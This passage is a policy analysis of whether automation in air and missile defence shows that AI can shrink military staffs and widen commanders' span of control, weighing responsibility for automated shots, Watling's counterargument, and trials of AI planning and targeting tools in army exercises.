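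When a veto fails this test, any human control over the engagement comes from the commander who authorised the class. The commander should ask whether the authorisation would be acceptable if nobody were watching the screen. If not, the class is too broad or the crew is too small to supervise it.

### Who answers for the shot

If software takes over 80% of a crew's work, the crew is still answerable for all of the shots, because nobody can discipline software. Under the Department of Defense's rules, everyone who authorises, directs or operates an autonomous weapon must take appropriate care and follow the law of war, and personnel remain responsible for the AI they develop, deploy and use. When a crew shrinks from five people to two, each of them has more engagements to answer for, even if better software keeps their workload from rising.

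Adding people does not divide responsibility the way it divides work. Two operators can split 30 tracks and check 15 each, but if both could have stopped the same wrong shot, neither is only half to blame. Each may also have assumed that the other was checking.

Blame can fall on the person closest to the launch. In 2003 it fell on the Patriot tactical director, although others had chosen his training, software and standby procedure. Bode and Watts describe operators in this position as unintentionally "set up to fail". It would be fairer to hold people answerable for what they could have known and changed. Testers would answer for weaknesses they found and did not report, commanders for the target classes, areas and hours they authorised, and operators for shots they had the time, information and power to stop.

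This would require a record of which rule led to each shot, who set the rule and what the crew saw. The Pentagon would also have to assign responsibilities beforehand. According to Military Times, Representative Don Bacon, a Nebraska Republican, told a 2025 hearing on military AI that the department "often struggles with too little clarity in who is responsible for what". A commander who has to answer for every preset rule can responsibly authorise only as many as he has time to understand, even if those rules leave the crew little to do during the raid.

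## Whether the air defence experience carries over to headquarters and land forces

The RUSI guide treats air defence as a precedent for military command in general. Set out in full, the argument runs roughly like this:

Premise 1: Automation eased span-of-control problems in air and missile defence.

Premise 2: Work in other headquarters resembles air defence in the respects that let automation help there.

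Conclusion: AI can ease span-of-control problems in other headquarters.

Kaushal and colleagues state premise 1 and the conclusion but not premise 2. Premise 1 is true in a limited sense. Automation let a very small crew direct a battalion's missiles, but the shoot-downs of 2003 raise doubts about how safely it did so. Premise 2 needs more scrutiny, because a staff planning a ground attack does very different work from a crew shooting down missiles.

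### What makes air defence easier to automate

Air defence software has to recognise only a few kinds of object, such as aircraft, drones and missiles. A brigade staff, which plans for several thousand soldiers, must consider enemy units, bridges, weather, fuel, refugees and how tired its own battalions are. Madison, McDowell and colleagues (2025), most of them at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory, describe land operations as "open systems" because a unit constantly interacts with things it does not control. They think commanders rely heavily on staffs because no commander can make sense of all this alone.

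Objects in the air also reveal a lot by moving. A radar can measure a track's speed and course, and physics limits where it can be ten seconds later. But an enemy company can sit in a wood for two days, and no one can tell from its position whether it plans to attack, retreat or wait for fuel. Movement can't help identify a building either. In 2015, American forces in Kunduz, Afghanistan, mistook a Doctors Without Borders hospital for a Taliban target and killed 42 people.

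An air defence crew chooses from a short list of actions, such as continuing to watch, assigning a weapon, firing or holding fire, while a brigade staff can write almost anything into an order, including a deception plan or a day's delay.

An air defence crew usually learns within minutes whether an interceptor hit. Land forces get slower and less clear feedback. Madison and colleagues cite Goose Green, in the 1982 Falklands War, where British forces struggled to judge how their own attack was going. After a failed attack, a staff may never find out whether the plan was bad or the enemy was lucky. This makes it hard to improve a planning tool, and hard for its users to learn when to trust it.

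The two kinds of work differ less in their use of a shared picture. Army headquarters have a common operating picture, a display shared by several commands. But a radar updates tracks automatically, while the ground picture depends much more on reports from people who may be busy, lost or out of contact. Air defenders can also lose their picture, as the crew of *Gettysburg* did.

Some headquarters staff do work quite similar to air defence. In artillery, for example, targets have coordinates and guns have known ranges. Kaushal and colleagues mention GIS Arta, Ukrainian software that distributes requests for fire among guns much faster than traditional methods do. Premise 2 is true of this sort of work but doubtful for much of the other work in a headquarters.

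### Assigning interceptors and planning an attack

In an invented example, interceptor A has a 90% chance of destroying missile 1 and a 60% chance of destroying missile 2, while interceptor B has chances of 80% and 30%. If A takes missile 1 and B takes missile 2, an average of 0.1 + 0.7 = 0.8 missiles get through. If they swap targets, the average is 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. A hurried person could easily miss the better plan because it gives up the best single shot. A computer can compare the possible pairings in a much larger raid, and the commander can tell it beforehand what to minimise.

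Suppose a brigade commander has three battalions, and each can attack by one of four routes at one of six times. That gives 24 choices per battalion and 24³, or 13,824, combinations. A computer can list them instantly, but it can't score them without predicting how the enemy will react, whether a bridge will hold and whether an exhausted battalion will keep going. Somebody also has to decide how many casualties to accept to take a hill. Two competent commanders could disagree about all of this. An enemy who can guess which plan the software will recommend will also prepare for it.

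Battalions in an attack also depend on each other more than Patriot batteries do when each defends its own sector. If one battalion is late clearing a road, the next can't use it. Adding a fourth battalion raises the number of pairs that might get in each other's way from three to six. Software can keep the timetables consistent, which would help.

But it can't do all of the commander's work with subordinates. Madison and colleagues describe two meetings that American commanders hold before an operation. In a confirmation briefing, subordinates restate the mission and the commander's intent to show they understand them. In a back briefing, they explain in detail how they will carry out the mission. If each meeting takes half an hour and the commander meets each subordinate separately, the meetings take four hours with four subordinates and six hours with six. Drafting the order faster does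 not shorten them. A commander could skip the meetings, but they are how commanders find misunderstandings and learn whose judgement to trust.

A defender of the guide could reply that AI does not need the features that helped fixed-rule automation. A language model can read a long order, a supply report and a confused message from a lieutenant, none of which a Patriot computer could use. This is a good reason to think AI might help where earlier automation could not, but it also weakens the analogy. If AI would work in headquarters for different reasons than automation did in air defence, Patriot's record is little evidence that it will work, and the evidence has to come from headquarters that use AI.

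### The case for smaller staffs

Staffs have grown even where the units they serve have not. According to the Marine Corps Association's *Flip the Rank Pyramid*, the wartime staff of a U.S. Marine battalion grew from five in the 1920s to six by the end of the Second World War and 11 today. A battalion of the Second World War was slightly smaller than one of the First. Benjamin Jensen, who studies military staffs, argues in American University's *AI is about to radically alter military command structures* (2025) that headquarters grew to handle more information and now suffer from "too many cooks in the kitchen". He expects AI agents, programs that pursue a goal through several steps, to do routine staff work with fewer people. RUSI's *Trust in AI*, by Christina Balis and Paul O'Neill, also calls for rethinking the size, location and composition of headquarters.

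Kaushal and colleagues explain how a reduction might happen. A military would look for bottlenecks, automate as much of the work there as possible and keep people for tasks that depend on context. A small unit could then plan, arrange its supplies and coordinate with neighbouring units without a large staff, and control weapons or drones that a higher headquarters used to hold. Its commander would have a wider span of control without a larger staff. Junior officers would need more training because they would have more authority.

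Clint Hinote, a retired U.S. Air Force lieutenant general, goes further in *Reimagining Command and Control with Human-Machine Teams* (2024), published by SCSP, the American partner in the guide. He wants commanders and their staffs to develop "command algorithms" through repeated simulations before a war, until the software reflects how the commander wants to fight. Subordinate headquarters would receive copies when the fighting starts. If the enemy cut their communications, these headquarters could still follow the commander's intentions, because the software would capture them in far more detail than a written order does.

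Under Hinote's plan, people would decide whether to go to war and set the limits on lethal force. Machines would identify targets and match weapons to them, subject to a human veto, and people and machines would choose tactics together. Staff officers would work "inside the loop", noticing when an algorithm departed from the commander's intent and correcting it while it kept running. For example, an algorithm might use up scarce missiles because it had miscalculated their chance of success. Hawley found a similar kind of supervision missing from Patriot's automatic mode.

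Eleven combatant commanders, who run American operations by region or function, answer to the Secretary of Defense. Hinote doubts that the secretary could cope with all their requests in a crisis, and suggests that an algorithm tuned to the secretary's priorities could sort them. That seems plausible for routine requests, but when two commanders have equally strong claims to the same ships, the one who is refused will want to talk to the secretary.

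Hinote calls his division of labour a set of hypotheses, expects some to be wrong and reports no trial. He also does not claim that it would need far fewer people. Commanders would spend more time preparing, and subordinate staffs would need to understand more deeply what the commander wants. He thinks a unit would be worse off if it switched off a faulty algorithm and returned to human-only command, so each headquarters would need people who could repair its algorithm during a battle. His proposal might widen a commander's span without shrinking the staff.

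Jensen and Strohmeyer (2025), in *Rethink Napoleonic Staff*, come closer to testing smaller staffs. They designed three staffs. The first gives each existing staff section its own AI agent. In the second, teams of agents offer the commander competing plans. The third, called "Adaptive", organises people and agents around a continuous cycle of planning and feedback. After three workshops with experienced officers, they used ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to judge how the designs would handle a Chinese blockade, a missile campaign and a landing. The models rated the Adaptive staff highest.

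The study also reports that smaller staffs consistently produced more viable options faster than larger ones. But the ranking comes from three language models' assessments of the staff designs, so it is weak evidence of how real officers would perform in them. Jensen and Strohmeyer's *Agentic Warfare and the Future of Military Operations*, a summary of the study, lists Strohmeyer as a director at Scale AI, which sells planning software to the military. Their main recommendation, a campaign of experiments with competing staff designs, is sensible.

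### Who gets the wider span

The same tools could also move control upwards. Kaushal and colleagues think China's People's Liberation Army (PLA) intends to use them this way. The PLA expects its communications to survive and AI to prevent information overload, which would let theatre commanders control tactical formations directly. The theatre commander's span would become very wide, and the headquarters in between would lose much of their work. If the tools went to lower units instead, a battalion commander might gain guns and drones while the theatre commander's span stayed the same.

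Kaushal and colleagues leave open which approach will work better. They warn that local control has its own risk, similar to that of algorithmic trading, which gave individual traders more control but made the market as a whole more complex and uncertain. Several battalions that can each act faster might act in ways that neither the enemy nor the other battalions expect.

Hinote hopes to get the benefits of both by developing the algorithms centrally and letting subordinates adapt them. He imagines two headquarters that each believe they have taken over from one that has lost contact. Both order the same unit to fire, and its algorithm rejects both orders, which alerts them to the confusion. This is a useful safeguard, although the unit does not fire while they sort it out. A bigger concern is that copies of an algorithm share its faults. A single trick could work against ten headquarters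 that rely on the same algorithm, unless somebody at each one notices, whereas an enemy would have to deceive ten staffs one by one if they planned separately.

With Missile Monitor, a group commander could direct the batteries or leave them to the battalions, so air defenders could switch between centralised and decentralised control. Land forces could build in the same flexibility, but a battalion can take over only if it still has officers who know how to plan. An army that centralised control and then cut those officers' posts would find it hard to return control to its battalions when communications failed.

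### Watling's reply

Jack Watling, who studies land warfare at RUSI, published the opposing case in February 2024, a month after the guide. *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces* (Watling, 2024) responds to military leaders who hoped that robots would make up for poor recruitment. Watling says there is no evidence that they will do so in land forces, and that robots are likely to increase both the number of people and the range of skills an army needs.

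He begins with a Ukrainian reconnaissance team he accompanied in June 2022. Its drone flew autonomously, but eight people had to drive into no-man's-land, set up communications and hold their position for hours. They included an operator, a technician, a communications specialist and soldiers to protect them. Others surveyed radio signals so that the team could plan the flight, and analysts studied the pictures afterwards.

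Watling then argues that some tasks need a minimum number of people that can't be reduced. He imagines a squad of 12 soldiers in three fire teams and gives it a small armed ground robot and a drone. Two teams must stay as they are, because the robot can't storm a trench, climb into a building or deal with prisoners. The third team provides covering fire, which a robot can do more accurately than a human machine-gunner. But somebody has to watch the robot. Watling has seen such machines keep shooting at targets they had already hit and get stuck at a farm gate. That person needs a companion in case of injury. The drone's operator, who sees only a screen, shouldn't be alone near the enemy either. If the teams are equal in size, the squad still needs 12 soldiers, eight in the assault teams and two pairs with the machines, although it may be much more lethal.

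Concentrating the robots saves some operators. Watling accepts that two people could oversee the engagements of a whole anti-tank platoon of robots. However, others must keep watch while those two sleep, and the robots need far more maintenance than machine guns do. In trials on Salisbury Plain and in the United States, autonomous vehicles drove into soft ground and got stuck. A battalion with such vehicles needs a recovery vehicle and crew, mechanics, and software specialists, whom civilian employers also want.

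His best evidence is the Reaper drone. A pilot and a sensor operator fly it, and a long mission needs three or four such crews, or six to eight people. The drone at first seemed to need fewer people than crewed aircraft, but it could collect much more imagery and signals intelligence than its crew could monitor, and making use of it took many analysts and technicians. By the 2010s, as many as 150 people could be involved in one Reaper orbit, about 95% of whom were not flight crew. Automated analysis has since reduced the number, but it is still well above what aerial reconnaissance used to need.

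The enemy also creates work. Soldiers have to survey the radio spectrum to protect their drones from jamming, and units need specialists to defend against enemy drones.

Watling makes a partial exception for air defence. He says a handful of people can survey a vast array of sensors and assign weapons to targets, as in an integrated air defence network, but many more are needed to keep the network integrated.

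### Operators, headcount and staffs

Watling and the guide disagree less than the title of his article suggests. They agree that one person can oversee more weapons, and Kaushal and colleagues, like Watling, warn against assuming that armies will shrink. Watling goes further and thinks armies are more likely to grow, but the Reaper is his only example with figures. Even in that case, the extra people produced more intelligence. An air force that wanted only what its old aircraft provided could presumably have managed with fewer analysts, but few commanders would leave useful pictures unexamined.

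His argument has little bearing on the guide's prediction that staffs can shrink. An infantry squad needs a minimum number of soldiers to enter trenches and guard prisoners, but an officer who drafts orders does neither. Headquarters also have a minimum size, though, because they work day and night. A section cut from six people to two can put only one on each 12-hour shift, with nobody to check that person's work.

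The Reaper problem could easily recur in a headquarters, because people will write more reports when a tool makes them easier to write. Small Wars Journal's *AI as a Higher Headquarters* (2026) describes a two-week exercise at the U.S. Army's staff college in which intelligence and executive summaries averaged 20 pages once AI wrote them, up from rarely more than three. At two minutes a page, reading one would take 40 minutes instead of six.

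### Headquarters that have tried it

In that exercise, 61 students acted as a division staff, and a single medical service officer with an AI system stood in for the corps headquarters above them. He had little experience of targeting or intelligence collection, yet he supplied the division with daily updates, damage assessments and new problems. The apparent reduction in staff is large, but the corps was fictional. If the AI reported that an enemy battery had been destroyed, that was true for the purposes of the exercise, whereas a real corps has to find out whether the battery was destroyed. So although the exercise is good evidence that AI can reduce the staff needed to run training, it is only weak evidence that AI can replace a headquarters in war.

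The most dramatic figures for real staffs come from targeting. CSET's *Building the Tech Coalition* describes how the U.S. Army's XVIII Airborne Corps and several technology companies developed the Maven Smart System, which uses AI to find and rank targets. In exercises, 20 soldiers with Maven were about as efficient as a targeting cell of 2,000 in the 2003 Iraq war, according to the Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance. However, sensors and networks also improved over those two decades, and an exercise is easier than a war. Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets* reports that the corps ultimately wants to help a commander process 1,000 tactical decisions an hour. A team of 20 could then spend an average of 72 seconds of one soldier's time on each decision.

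Joe O'Callaghan, a retired colonel who led Maven's development at the corps, has claimed a smaller saving for a broader task. He said on a podcast that staffs could plan an operation on the scale of the Iraq war with a tenth of the people, according to Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff*, which relays a report in The Economist. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* says Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, ten times what was possible before. The strike count doesn't show how many people chose the targets or how many choices were wrong. Targeting is also the part of staff work most like air defence, so success there is weaker evidence about planning an attack.

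The most detailed account of planning with AI comes from three captains on a brigade staff of the 101st Airborne Division, writing in 2026 for the Modern War Institute. During an exercise at Fort Polk, Louisiana, their plans officer stood at a map and described a defence aloud for 20 minutes. Half an hour later, an AI tool had turned the transcript into a first draft of the brigade's order. The staff sent its battalions a warning order within an hour of hearing from the division, and finished three full orders in about 23 hours each. The captains say this is much faster than most brigades, but they give no figures for the same staff without the tools.

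The drafts contained wrong unit names, invented control measures and travel times that were off by 30 to 60 minutes. Any of these could have led one unit to fire on another. The section chiefs caught these errors because they knew the work and checked everything. The staff also devised the plan, the most important step, without AI. They spent the time they saved thinking about the plan, and don't report that the brigade needed fewer officers or could have commanded more battalions. So the tools may well have eased the strain on the staff, roughly as the guide predicts, without widening anyone's span of control.

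The 1st Armored Division's chief logistics officer says that AI drafts save about five days in preparing orders, according to the U.S. Army's *1st Armored Division employs AI to sharpen combat edge*. Whether an army turns such savings into smaller staffs depends partly on what its officers want, since they could just as easily keep a large staff and ask it for more plans. *From Tools to Teammates* (Neads, Galbreath and Farrell, 2021), which draws on interviews with 17 Australian Army officers about automation, stresses how much officers' attitudes affect the use of new technology. In 1940, for example, France had tanks that were in many respects better than Germany's, but its officers doubted that conscripts could use them to attack.

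Checking does not always work as well as it did at Fort Polk. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game at the U.S. Army War College in July 2025 in which a team asked Scale AI's Donovan, running GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan looked reasonable but ignored limits on resources. The players noticed this only after half an hour, and one still defended the plan, saying, "The machine said it was okay." Wilcox and Metcalf conclude that such tools do not yet justify a major reorganisation of staffs. They call their evidence anecdotal, and GPT-4o is now an old model.

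The U.S. Army's largest trial is Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), a new system for moving data between units and headquarters, which the 4th Infantry Division has been testing. Brig. Gen. Michael Kaloostian expects it to change how the Army organises itself. *Here's how the Army is scaling its Next Gen C2 platform* (Breaking Defense, 2025) reports that the division at first had to add an organisation. It set up a support element under its chief of staff to integrate the new equipment, and a laboratory at Fort Carson, Colorado, for the companies' engineers. The support staff and engineers are the kind of people Watling says are needed to keep a network integrated, though some may leave once the system is mature.

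The division used NGC2 in an exercise with about 8,900 people in California in July 2026. Its commander, Maj. Gen. Patrick Ellis, said afterwards that the volume of fires had risen by 60% and that each target took less than four minutes to process, according to AFCEA's *The U.S. Army’s Next Generation Command and Control Is ‘Ready,’ Leader Says*. A multinational brigade and a battalion from another formation took part alongside the division's own units, so the exercise could have tested whether a headquarters with better tools can take on more subordinates. Ellis did not say how large his staff was or how many units it could have directed without NGC2.
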